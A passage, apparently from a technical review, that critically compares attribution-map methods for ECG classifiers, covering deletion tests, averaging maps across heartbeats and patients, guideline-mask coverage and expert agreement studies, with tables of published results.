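| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
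| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Saliency | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values estimated with a simple model, as in LIME) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Two entries look doubtful. The published average for integrated gradients fits a pointing-game value of 0.64 better than 0.68. The results for saliency and guided backpropagation are also identical to four decimal places, so the software may have computed plain gradients for both.

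Most of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the localization score. Its value of 0.48 means roughly 65% of the top-ranked points were in abnormal beats, compared with 37% for integrated gradients and 20% for a random ranking. But a map scores higher if it fills the whole beat. If the network recognizes a ventricular beat from its QRS complex alone, a faithful map has to place its remaining top-ranked points elsewhere, possibly outside the beat. An atrial premature beat may be recognizable mainly because it comes early, in which case the preceding normal beat matters too.

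On the degradation score, Grad-CAM is practically tied with four other methods. Using windows makes the comparison fairer because the deleted stretches are at least 64 ms long for every method, however scattered its map is. Using a single lead also removes the disadvantage that Grad-CAM's map doesn't distinguish between leads. These differences from the Utrecht study could explain why Grad-CAM came last there and first here.

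Suh and colleagues published another comparison in 2024, *Visual interpretation of deep learning model in ECG classification*. Arends and colleagues cite it, among other work, when noting that there is no agreed way to choose an attribution method.

### How the filler changed the winner

Goettling and colleagues trained two networks to detect atrial fibrillation from lead II and tested 13 methods with two fillers on both. The short-term network combines information over at most 0.6 seconds before a final averaging step, while the long-term network can do so over the full ten seconds. As the test replaced more points, the researchers measured the rise in the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The table gives the area under this curve relative to its maximum, so higher is better.

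| Ranking | Interpolation, short-term | Interpolation, long-term | Zeros, short-term | Zeros, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.261 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM+ (Grad-CAM with positive gradients only) | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.297 |
| Gradient times input | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Random | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

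Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that shows only evidence for the predicted class, did best on average when values were replaced by interpolation. When they were set to zero instead, it did no better than a random ranking. Gradient times input then did best for both networks, which fits the two-input example because this method estimates the effect of setting a value to zero.

Goettling and colleagues trusted the interpolation results more. Replacing random points with zeros raised the loss immediately, while interpolating them had little effect until about 70% of the points were replaced. Their argument against zeros is convincing, because the early rise shows that the zeros themselves disturb the network. But the random test does not show that interpolation is harmless over continuous stretches. With 70% of the points removed at random, the remaining ones are still only about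 7 ms apart on average, close enough to reconstruct most of the trace. A random ranking that removed whole stretches would have been a fairer control.

Interpolation also has a problem specific to atrial fibrillation. It can smooth away the rapid small waves that replace the P-wave, but it cannot insert a P-wave, so the network may still classify the altered ECG as atrial fibrillation. Goettling and colleagues suggest exchanging such features between patients with and without the condition. Generating counterfactual ECGs is a similar approach.

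The choice of filler can also affect later research. In *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026) pre-trained versions of these networks to detect P-waves or measure rhythm. They then used deep Taylor decomposition to show that P-wave training directed importance toward the P-waves. If the earlier study had relied on zeros as filler, gradient times input would have been the natural choice of attribution method, but its maps in that study highlighted P-waves much less consistently.

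### Choosing controls

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports both deletion and insertion tests and includes a random control. Deleting the top 20% of points reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random points. The random result shows how much of the drop any deletion would have caused. Restoring the top 30% brought back 91.3% of the original confidence, and the area under the insertion curve was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a random ranking.

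The results are still hard to interpret because the study does not specify which filler was used for them. It also reports only one set of figures for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, without stating which method produced the ranking. The highlighted points probably formed continuous stretches, while random points are scattered, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Wave height might also explain the drop. Each recording in this study is a single beat of 187 points, cut out around the R-peak. Always deleting the 37 points nearest the R-peak, without using the network, would remove about 20% of the beat, including much of the QRS complex, and might cause a similar drop.

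An auditor can test these explanations with two more controls. The first shifts the patient's own mask by a random amount of time, which keeps the number and length of the gaps the same. The second ranks the points by their absolute voltage or by the steepness of the trace. Ranking by steepness is similar to the edge detector that Song and colleagues used as a baseline for images. None of the four ECG studies describes a control based on voltage or steepness, although several of the methods they tested are known to have amplitude bias.

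Using fixed-length windows for every method reduces the effect of scattered maps. The auditor should also repeat the test with at least two fillers and report the results separately, since an average could hide a reversal like the one in *xECGArch*. To see how artificial the altered ECGs are, the auditor can train a small network to identify the replaced points, as Rong and colleagues did for images. Their network made almost no mistakes when the filler was constant. If the auditor's network identifies an ECG filler as easily, the auditor should try a more realistic one before drawing conclusions from the size of the drop.

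## Combining maps across heartbeats and patients

Even an attribution method that passes every test produces a separate map for each patient, and a few hand-picked maps are poor evidence for an audit. If a network uses the ST segment in only one in five of the patients it diagnoses with ischemia, someone who looks through 20 of their maps still has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that highlights it. That map may well be the one published. Arends and colleagues warn against such cherry-picking and consider maps combined over many patients more robust.

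Attribution maps are much easier to combine for ECGs than for photographs, because the P-wave, QRS complex and T-wave follow one another in almost every heartbeat, while an object can be anywhere in a photograph. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) is an early example of combining them. The researchers trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on single heartbeats of eight types, divided each beat's saliency map into blocks, and compared the blocks between types. They also analysed misclassified beats separately, which many later studies did not.

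### Lining up the beats

The simpler of the two procedures that Wagner and colleagues use starts by finding the R-peaks. Around each one, they cut out the stretch from 300 ms before the peak to 500 ms after it, from both the ECG and its attribution map. At 100 measurements per second, this gives 80 time points per lead. They then average the pieces over beats and patients. If every patient is to count equally, the average at time τ from the R-peak in lead *m* is:

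average(τ, m) = (1/N) × Σ_n [(1/B_n) × Σ_b a_n(r_nb + τ, m)]

N is the number of patients, B_n is the number of beats from patient *n*, r_nb is the time of that patient's R-peak *b*, and a_n is the patient's attribution map. Without the inner average over each patient's beats, a patient with a heart rate of 100 beats per minute would count for more than one with a rate of 60.

The result is easy to read because it can be drawn over an average heartbeat, but only the R-peaks are aligned. In a patient with a PR interval of 300 ms, the P-wave starts about 340 ms before the R-peak and is partly cut off, which is a problem when auditing a model for atrioventricular block. At 100 beats per minute, the next beat's P-wave already appears at the end of the window. T-waves also come earlier when the heart beats faster, so averaging blurs their scores.

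Gumpfer and colleagues avoid some of the blurring by stretching or compressing every beat to 500 time steps, but this distorts durations. A normal 90 ms QRS complex fills 68 steps at 90 beats per minute, while a 130 ms complex, wide enough for bundle branch block, fills only 65 steps at 60 beats per minute. The rescaled beats can show where importance falls in the cycle but not how wide the highlighted complex was.

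Finding the R-peak is also harder in some of the patients of most interest. In left bundle branch block, the R-wave is often notched, so a detector may pick the first peak in one patient and the second in another. Gumpfer and colleagues located the R-peaks using only lead I, so they expect slightly less sharp results for left and right bundle branch block.

### Averaging by segment

The other procedure of Wagner and colleagues doesn't depend on fixed distances from the R-peak. A separate segmentation network reads the ECG and estimates, for every time point, the probability that it belongs to each of 24 segment classes. The importance of segment *s* in lead *m* is then the average attribution in that lead, weighted by these probabilities:

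A(s, m) = Σ_t p_s(t) × a(t, m) / Σ_t p_s(t)

For example, take five successive time points near the S-wave in V1:

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of S-wave | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attribution score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.3 and the probabilities to 2, so the S-wave in V1 scores 0.65. Averaging only points 3 and 4, where the S-wave is the likely class, would give 0.7. With weights, the user doesn't have to draw a sharp border where the ECG has none, such as between the ST segment and the T-wave. The method also works for a late P-wave or an early T-wave, provided the segmentation network recognises it.

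Any mistake by the segmentation network assigns importance to the wrong wave, and the effect is largest for short waves. At 100 measurements per second, a 20 ms Q-wave is two points long, so if the segmentation is one point late, one of the two points counted as Q-wave belongs to the upstroke of the R-wave. A difference in importance between the Q-, R- and S-waves is therefore weak evidence until the segmentation has been checked on the patients concerned, particularly since their waves are abnormal.

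The formula also averages importance over time points instead of summing it. A Q-wave of two points with an average score of 0.6 therefore ranks above a T-wave of 16 points with an average score of 0.3, although the T-wave's total importance is four times as large. Either summary is valid, but a paper that reports "the importance of the T-wave" has to specify which one it used.

### Four conditions in two networks

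Wagner and colleagues combined the maps of the 100 most confident predictions for each class. They used saliency, which had done best in their amplitude test, on both the small convolutional network and the larger residual one. Their analysis covers left ventricular hypertrophy, left bundle branch block, and infarctions of the front (anterior) and lower (inferior) walls of the heart. They conclude that the results broadly agree with the rules experts use, but the agreement is incomplete.

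The most interesting mismatch is in hypertrophy, where the S-wave received little relevance even though the usual rule adds its depth in V1 or V2 to the height of the R-wave in V5 or V6. Amplitude bias can't explain this, because a network that simply added the two measurements would have the same saliency for both waves. So if the maps are faithful, the networks did not learn the rule in its textbook form.

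The networks may not have needed to use the S-wave in V1 and V2, because a thick left ventricle tends to deepen it while making the R-wave on the left side of the chest taller, so a network can learn a good deal about one from the other. The labels may also reflect other criteria for hypertrophy, including changes in the ST segment and T-wave. Alternatively, the segmentation may have assigned part of the S-wave to neighbouring segments. Making the S-wave in V1 and V2 deeper and measuring the change in output would help to separate these explanations, because a segmentation error affects the summary of the map but not the network's response.

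It is easier to check whether a map highlights the right leads for anterior infarction, which shows mainly in the chest leads, than for inferior infarction, which shows in II, III and aVF. Lead I equals lead II minus lead III, so relevance on lead I would not be an error in inferior infarction, even though a cardiologist would look at the other three leads. For left bundle branch block, most of the relevance should fall on the QRS complex on both sides of the chest, with its deep S-wave in V1 and V2 and broad R-wave in V5 and V6.

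### A different network and signed scores

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, studied a network that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service. Bender and colleagues took 200 ECGs from each of three groups in a Chinese database: patients with atrial fibrillation, patients with left bundle branch block, and healthy people. They computed integrated gradients with a flat baseline, then averaged the signed scores over whole recordings, single leads and aligned heartbeats.

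| Output explained | Median of the lead averages, patients | Median of the lead averages, healthy people | Average beat, patients | Average beat, healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | Positive throughout, highest around the R-peak | Negative at the QRS complex and especially the P-wave |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.0001 | −0.0002 | Positive at the QRS complex | Negative at the P- and T-waves |

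The medians look negligible only because they are averages over 4,096 time points. An average of 0.0002 in a single lead adds about 0.8 to the score z.

One of the main findings of Bender and colleagues is that a recording's average score rises with the network's predicted probability. This would happen whatever the network had learned. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the recording and its output for the flat baseline. That baseline is the same for every patient, so the average over a whole recording is just the network's output on another scale.

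The averages per lead contain new information, because completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the leads. In every lead, patients had significantly higher averages than healthy people, with the largest difference in V1 for both conditions. This makes sense medically, because the small rapid waves of atrial fibrillation are often easiest to see in V1, and left bundle branch block usually produces a deep S-wave there. In V4 to V6, however, the median for left bundle branch block was close to zero, and Bender and colleagues suspect that the network did not learn the signs on the left side. As with the missing S-wave in hypertrophy, signs on one side of the chest may have been enough for the network to make the diagnosis. A signed average can also be close to zero because strong evidence for and against the diagnosis cancels out within the same lead.

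The aligned beats give the best evidence in the study. In healthy people, the method scored the P-wave as strong evidence against atrial fibrillation despite its small height. A T-wave pointing in the normal direction also counted against bundle branch block, while the abnormal T-wave in patients received only small positive scores. Averaging unsigned maps from patients alone, however many, would not have shown that the network uses normal waves as evidence of health.

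The high scores on R-peaks in atrial fibrillation are harder to interpret. Bender and colleagues argue that the network presumably uses the irregular distances between the peaks, since the QRS complex looks much the same with and without this condition. They may be right, but integrated gradients with a flat baseline tends to give tall waves high scores anyway. The change from negative scores in healthy people to positive ones in patients doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the scores have to add up to a higher total in patients and much of any total will fall on the tallest wave.

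Bender and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on PTB-XL, a set of much older recordings made in another country with different equipment, and got similar average beats. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the Chinese recordings, but they could still come from a peculiarity of the method, which was the same both times.

### Which maps go in, and how

Choosing the 100 most confident predictions shows clearly what the network treats as a typical case, with fewer doubtful labels, but it can also exclude a whole group of patients. Suppose a network identifies 150 patients from one pattern, with probabilities around 0.98, and another 50 from a second pattern, with probabilities around 0.90. The top 100 would probably exclude everyone in the second group, and the average map would make it look as if the network uses only one pattern.

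Gumpfer and colleagues use only true positives, meaning patients who have the condition and whom the network classified correctly. This makes sense when the aim is to compare maps with the signs of a disease, but for an audit it leaves out the most suspicious cases. If a network has learned a shortcut, patients who have the shortcut feature but not the disease will appear among the false positives. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot detect faulty reasoning on recordings without the condition. Averaging the maps separately for each kind of error would take little extra work.

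Averaging can also cancel scores with opposite signs. If a point scores +3 in one patient and −3 in another, the signed average is 0, while the average absolute value is 3. This happens easily when a wave points up in some patients and down in others. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation, but it also stops random noise from canceling. Suppose a point has a true gradient of 0.5 in every patient, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 patients, the signed average is about 0.5, give or take 0.1, which is clearly different from zero. The average absolute value is about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a point with noise and no true gradient. The standard error of that difference is 0.09, so the effect is barely distinguishable from noise. Saliency always takes absolute values, so weak but consistent effects are easy to miss in a combined saliency map. Averaging the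 raw gradients as well would recover the effects that have the same sign in most patients.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight each patient gets. If one patient's scores add up to 10, with 80% on the QRS complex, and another's add up to 1, with 20% on it, pooling the scores puts 75% of the total on the QRS complex. Averaging the two percentages gives 50%. Gumpfer and colleagues rescale the positive scores in each map so that the highest is 1, then discard everything below 0.05. The rescaling stops a few patients with very large scores from dominating, but it makes every map depend on its highest point. If a map has one spike of 1 and 200 points at 0.04, the discarded points add up to 8, eight times the spike's score.

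### A baseline with its own heartbeat

Alignment matters even before any averaging if the baseline input is a real ECG, because integrated gradients can give high scores wherever the patient's ECG and the baseline are out of step. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* proposes a simple remedy, which is to slide the baseline along by up to one heartbeat and keep the shift with the best match:

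shift = the value of p that maximises |Σ_k t_k × b_((k+p) mod P)|

Here, t is the recording, b is the baseline and P is the length of one baseline heartbeat in samples. The researchers tested this on 54 people who wore a wireless ECG during seven activities, from sitting to running. A residual network recognised the activity from three leads with 98.5% accuracy. The baseline was an ECG recorded while sitting. To combine the scores, the researchers divided the interval between R-peaks into four equal parts. The two middle parts almost always scored higher than the outer two, which contain the QRS complex. The researchers concluded that the network relied mostly on the T- and P-waves.

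Correcting the starting point helps, but a single shift cannot correct for a difference in heart rate. If the baseline has 60 beats per minute and the recording has 120, every second R-peak in the recording has no matching R-peak in the baseline. Where the QRS complexes line up, they differ little from the baseline, so they get low scores however much the network uses them.

Dividing the heartbeat into quarters is also a doubtful way to locate the P-wave. With a normal PR interval of 160 ms, the P-wave begins roughly 200 ms before the next R-peak. At 150 beats per minute, each quarter lasts 100 ms and the P-wave falls in the third. At 60 beats per minute, each quarter lasts 250 ms, so the whole P-wave falls in the last quarter, along with the start of the QRS complex. The high scores in the third quarter may therefore come from the P-wave in runners, but are unlikely to in people standing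 still.

### What disappears in an average

Averaging maps over aligned beats discards the time between beats, which is one of the two main criteria for diagnosing atrial fibrillation. Wagner et al. and Bender et al. both name this as a limitation, and Bender et al. therefore consider their results for bundle branch block more robust than those for atrial fibrillation.

Averaging can also hide a single abnormal beat. If a network relies on one premature beat, which has an attribution score of 1, and ignores the nine normal beats around it, the patient's average is 0.1. Averaging across patients can likewise hide the unusual ones. If five patients in 100 have a score of 1 at some point in the map and the other 95 have a score of 0 there, the average is 0.05, which is barely visible on a heatmap. Yet those five could be the patients whose predictions depend on a shortcut.

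Bender and colleagues found such cases by looking at recordings one by one. In several patients whose atrial fibrillation the network missed, the scores were concentrated on noise or drift. For one of them, the network predicted a probability of 0.008, and the scores clustered around a disturbance in V1. That patient has a weight of only 0.5% in an average over 200 recordings. Histograms like those of Gumpfer and colleagues preserve more detail than an average because they show how often each score occurs at each point in the beat. Clustering the aligned maps can also separate groups with different patterns.

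Combined maps can leave out patients whose ECGs are hard to process automatically. In *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms*, Berger, Preuer and colleagues (2026) averaged saliency over heartbeats and age groups after software had marked the waves in each ECG. They excluded 17.6% of the recordings because the marking failed or gave implausible values, and abnormal rhythms and conduction problems were more common among these. The combined maps therefore mainly describe how the network behaves on ECGs with fewer such abnormalities.

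An average also hides which leads a network uses together in the same patient. If a network uses only V1 in half the patients and only V6 in the other half, its average map can be identical to that of a network that uses both leads at half strength in everyone. If V1 were badly recorded, the first network would fail in many patients, while the second might still work.

Combining maps from more patients reduces random noise but not a method's systematic bias. For each method and condition, Gumpfer and colleagues compared the size of the score with the size of the voltage at up to 500,000 points. Averaged over four conditions, the rank correlation was 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for the plain gradient. The sampling error was below 0.005, so the large sample made the estimate of the bias more precise without reducing the bias itself.

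Combined shares can therefore match clinical expectations because of the attribution method rather than what the network learned. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports combined shares of 61.4% for the QRS complex, 19.7% for the P-wave, 14.2% for the T-wave and 4.7% for the rest, and describes them as in line with clinical expectations. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and integrated gradients would favour the QRS complex in almost any network. Repeating the calculation with absolute voltage instead of attribution scores would show how much of the 61.4% can be reproduced without a network.

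## Comparing maps with clinical guidelines and clinicians' judgement

Combined importance shares mean little without something to compare them with. Cardiology guidelines provide a reference for many diagnoses by naming the part of the heartbeat to examine, such as the ST segment for ischemia. Researchers can also ask experts to mark the important parts of individual ECGs, or ask doctors to judge the maps. These comparisons all measure plausibility, so a good result doesn't establish that the network uses the highlighted part.

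### Masks for three parts of the beat

Gumpfer and colleagues trained four networks on PTB-XL, one each for atrioventricular (AV) block, ischemia, right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on unseen recordings. For each condition, two cardiologists defined a mask marking the parts of the rescaled heartbeat that doctors should examine according to the guidelines.

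| Condition | Region in the mask | Share of the beat inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| AV block | PR interval | 34.0% |
| Ischemia | ST segment | 38.1% |
| Right or left bundle branch block | QRS complex | 31.9% |

The last column shows the coverage that random maps achieved, and these shares look too high. At 75 beats per minute, 38.1% of a beat is about 305 ms, while a normal ST segment lasts 80–120 ms. The three regions also add up to 104% of the beat, although they should not overlap and should leave room for the T-wave. The masks therefore seem to be wider than the regions they are named after, and some of the importance credited to the ST segment probably lies on neighbouring waves. Gumpfer and colleagues tested other boundaries. The ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same when they moved each edge by up to 10 of the beat's 500 time steps. When they widened the masks by 20 steps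 on each side, the ischemia mask included part of the QRS complex, and several methods that had scored below chance now scored above chance.

The same mask applies to all 12 leads, but clinicians following the guidelines look for ischemia mostly in V1 to V6 and for bundle branch block in V1, V2, V5 and V6. A map therefore gets full credit for highlighting the right moment in an uninformative lead.

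### Coverage and its worst case

Coverage is the percentage of a method's positive importance that falls inside the mask, added up over all beats, leads and time steps:

coverage = 100 × Σ (M_t × R⁺) / Σ R⁺

M_t is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and R⁺ is the positive part of the score after rescaling. Only correctly recognised patients count. Because the masks differ in size, Gumpfer and colleagues also compute a normalized coverage:

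normalized coverage = 100 × (coverage − chance) / (100 − chance)

Chance is the coverage of a random map. A result of 0% means the method did no better than chance, and 100% means all the importance fell inside the mask.

For ischemia, LRP with the SIGN modification had a coverage of 63.8%. The coverage expected by chance was 38.1%, so the normalized coverage was (63.8 − 38.1)/(100 − 38.1), or 41.5%. Ordinary LRP with the epsilon rule had a coverage of 4.6%, or about −54% when normalized. The lowest possible value for this mask is −62%, so ordinary LRP highlighted almost nothing in the region.

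Gumpfer and colleagues rank the methods by their lowest normalized coverage across the four conditions. They argue that a hospital chooses a method once and then uses it for whatever condition comes up, so a good average could hide a failure on one of them. This ranking makes sense for a general-purpose tool, but someone auditing only an ischemia model can look at the ischemia column.

### Thirteen methods on four conditions

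The table gives the normalized coverage in percent, ordered by the worst case. The second column is the average rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the voltage. VarGrad scores each point by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the ECG.

| Method | Correlation with voltage | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
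| LRP (epsilon rule) with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| SmoothGrad with SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Gradient with SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 31.0 | −2.9 | 12.3 | 27.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.33 | 32.6 | −5.5 | 80.9 | 75.8 |
| LRP (αβ rule) | 0.43 | 60.8 | −6.9 | 44.5 | 93.3 |
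| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 65.8 | 0.9 | −11.2 | 6.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.65 | −7.6 | −33.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, nearly always ischemia. Gradient times input and the three SIGN variants, which replace the voltage with its sign, stayed above chance on every condition.

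The correlations show that methods that multiply by the voltage tend to follow the height of the trace. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly by construction. The averages for the SIGN variants look better than the individual results. Gradient with SIGN averages 0.08, but its correlation is −0.34 for AV block and 0.39 for left bundle branch block. Some correlation is legitimate in bundle branch block, because the tall part of the beat is the part that matters.

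Amplitude bias alone doesn't explain the failures on ischemia. Gradient times input multiplies every gradient by the voltage and still placed 47.7% of its importance in the ST mask, while ordinary LRP placed only 4.6% there. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient times input did better because it does not subtract a baseline, but LRP has no baseline input either, and it did worst. The large ε in their version of LRP is a more likely reason for the gap, since LRP with a negligible ε often gives the same scores as gradient times input.

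The confidence intervals are narrow (40.0% to 43.1% for the worst case of LRP with SIGN), but they account only for variation in the choice of test patients. Each condition had a single network. Maps can change considerably after retraining, so the order of methods with similar scores could change too.

### Why bundle branch block is an easy test

In bundle branch block, the region that matters for the diagnosis is also the tallest part of the beat. A program that assigned all importance to the R-peak in every patient, without using a network, would have a normalized coverage of 100% for both types of bundle branch block, but −52% for AV block and −62% for ischemia. Several methods in the table show a milder form of the same pattern.

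Gumpfer and colleagues included the voltage as a control map. It scored 42.3% for right bundle branch block and 21.5% for left, well below integrated gradients. But integrated gradients could score higher simply because its map is more sharply peaked. Squaring the voltage would also concentrate the control map on the QRS complex and raise its coverage, without using any information from a network.

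Coverage also doesn't capture the most useful difference between the methods in these two conditions. The combined maps show that methods with strong amplitude bias assign most of the importance to one point, usually the R-peak, while the SIGN variants spread it along the QRS complex. Doctors diagnose bundle branch block from the width and shape of the complex, so the SIGN variants' maps fit the guidelines better. Both patterns get the same coverage score because the mask covers the whole complex.

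### One network and two correct maps

Gumpfer and colleagues measured plausibility and deliberately left out tests of faithfulness. They ran no randomization tests, and they avoided deletion tests because altered ECGs may not resemble real ones. Low coverage can therefore mean either that the attribution method failed or that the network doesn't use the guideline region. For example, an ischemia network could rely on the T-wave, which often also changes shape in ischemia.

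They reply that all 13 methods explained the same network for each condition, so the network cannot be responsible for the differences between methods. They conclude that methods which disagree about a fixed network "cannot all be tracking it equally well", and that the ranking is informative even if the absolute coverage isn't.

The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the methods measure the same thing, and gradient times input and SIGN do not. In the earlier two-input model, gradient times input gave the ST segment 40% of the importance and SIGN gave it 91%, and both results were correct.

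The same reasoning could explain the largest gap in the ischemia results. Adding SIGN to LRP amounts to dividing each score by the size of the voltage at that point. If the important points outside the mask are 15 times as far from zero as the ST segment (for instance, 1.5 mV compared with 0.1 mV), the division would raise the ST segment's share from 4.6% to 42%, ignoring the rescaling of the maps. A ratio of 37 would raise it to the full 63.8%. The two maps could therefore come from the same backward pass through the same network, with no error in either.

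Gumpfer and colleagues count only positive scores, which offers another explanation for the plain gradient's poor result. The plain gradient and its SIGN variant differ only in the signs of their scores, and counting only positive ones removes the evidence from a lowered ST segment on the plain gradient map but not on the SIGN map. The −8.6% for ischemia therefore does not measure how well saliency works, because saliency uses the size of the gradient. Saliency did best in the amplitude test of Wagner and colleagues.

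Some of the results support SIGN. LRP with SIGN placed 87.0% of its importance in the QRS mask for right bundle branch block, which it would not have done if it merely favoured flat stretches of the trace. The map clearly changes with the condition, although the patients change too. Computing maps from all four networks on the same ECGs would show how much of the change comes from the networks.

Gumpfer, Guckert and Hannig co-wrote both the 2026 comparison and *SIGNed explanations* (Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SIGN, the method that performed best in the comparison. They disclose this, and they applied one public pipeline to every method. But counting only positive scores suits SIGN particularly well, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison with absolute scores.

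Auditors who use the ranking also risk circular reasoning. If they choose the method with the highest coverage and then use it to check whether a model follows the guidelines, their choice has already made a favourable answer more likely.

### Agreement and use measured together

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) examined two networks that estimate the ejection fraction from heart ultrasound videos. Experts had outlined the left ventricle, where a doctor would measure, and the study tested both whether the maps agreed with this outline and whether the networks used the region. The maps overlapped with the outlined area at 3.55 times the chance level for one network and 4.20 times for the other, so the two networks looked similar by this measure.

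Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, and compared the effect with that of replacing an equally large control region. Replacing the ventricle affected the first network's predictions twice as much as replacing the control region, and the second network's six times as much. In 62% of the first network's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the highlighted area outside it changed the prediction much. The maps for these cases still overlapped with the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance.

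They also tested whether high overlap identifies the cases in which the network depends more on the ventricle. The AUROC was 0.52 for the first network, which is close to chance, and 0.67 for the second. They used a form of relevance propagation for the first network and Grad-CAM for the second, so part of the difference may come from the methods. The finding that overlap was uninformative within the first network doesn't depend on this comparison.

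The experiment could be adapted to ECGs by replacing the ST segment and, as a control, an equally long stretch elsewhere. The replacement would have to cover every beat. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two outlined frames of a 32-frame video, the effect was no larger than for the control region, presumably because the other 30 frames contained enough information. A ten-second ECG is similarly redundant because it contains about ten beats.

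### Expert markings on twenty ECGs

A fixed mask is the same for every patient with a condition. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues instead asked experts to mark individual recordings in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026). CineECG turns a 12-lead ECG into a path that follows the electrical impulse over time through a three-dimensional model of the heart. The researchers wanted to know whether importance scores make more sense to experts on this path than on the usual traces.

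They used 8,000 PTB-XL recordings to develop a network that separates normal from abnormal ECGs with 83% accuracy. A second network, which received only the CineECG path, reached 79%. Two experts then diagnosed 20 other ECGs without seeing the labels or the predictions, and marked the important stretches separately on the traces and on the path. The researchers transferred the first network's scores to the path by adding up the scores of all 12 leads at each moment.

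They measured agreement mainly with the Dice score. If A is the set of highlighted points and B the set of points that the experts marked:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

| Scores from | Shown on | Dice | Rank correlation with the markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-lead network | CineECG path | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| CineECG network | CineECG path | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 12-lead network | 12 traces | 0.47 | 0.18 |

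The evidence is weak for Dobiczek and colleagues' conclusion that moving the scores onto the path improves the localization of abnormal features. They chose the attribution method, the treatment of negative scores and the cut-off for "highlighted" by maximizing the Dice score on the same 20 cases, so all the results are probably too high. The experts also marked the two displays separately, so 0.56 and 0.47 measure agreement with different markings, and those on the path may have been easier to match.

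The Dice scores also lack a chance level for comparison. A map that highlights the whole recording has a Dice score of 2f/(1 + f), where f is the share that the experts marked. If they marked 39% of the recording, this map would score 0.56. Dice scores in the second row of the table reached 0.49 with almost no rank correlation between the maps and the markings, so a moderate Dice score can be weak evidence of agreement.

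On the CineECG path, agreement between the map and the experts was higher when the network's diagnosis differed from theirs (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this as a sign that the map can highlight the right abnormality even when the network's diagnosis is wrong, and suggest using it for debugging. The result could also mean that overlap with the experts has little to do with how the network reached its diagnosis. With only 20 cases in total, the difference may be due to chance.

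One example from Dobiczek and colleagues shows amplitude bias in an individual patient. Integrated gradients gave high scores to parts of the QRS complex, but the scores fell sharply where the trace crossed zero. Most of the T-wave stayed below the cut-off, although the experts had marked it. Dobiczek and colleagues argue that the three-dimensional display masks such gaps and presents a cohesive region. Masking the gaps is a drawback for an auditor, because they are a warning about the method. Adding up the leads also removes the information about which lead mattered.

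### Asking doctors about heatmaps

Some researchers have shown the maps to clinicians instead of comparing them with reference regions. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) chose a task that doctors cannot do themselves, telling a patient's sex from the ECG. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, an earlier study by Hicks and colleagues, had used Grad-CAM on a network with more than 90% accuracy and identified the downslope of the R-wave as a crucial feature. Storås and colleagues wanted to see whether physicians would recognise such a feature on the maps.

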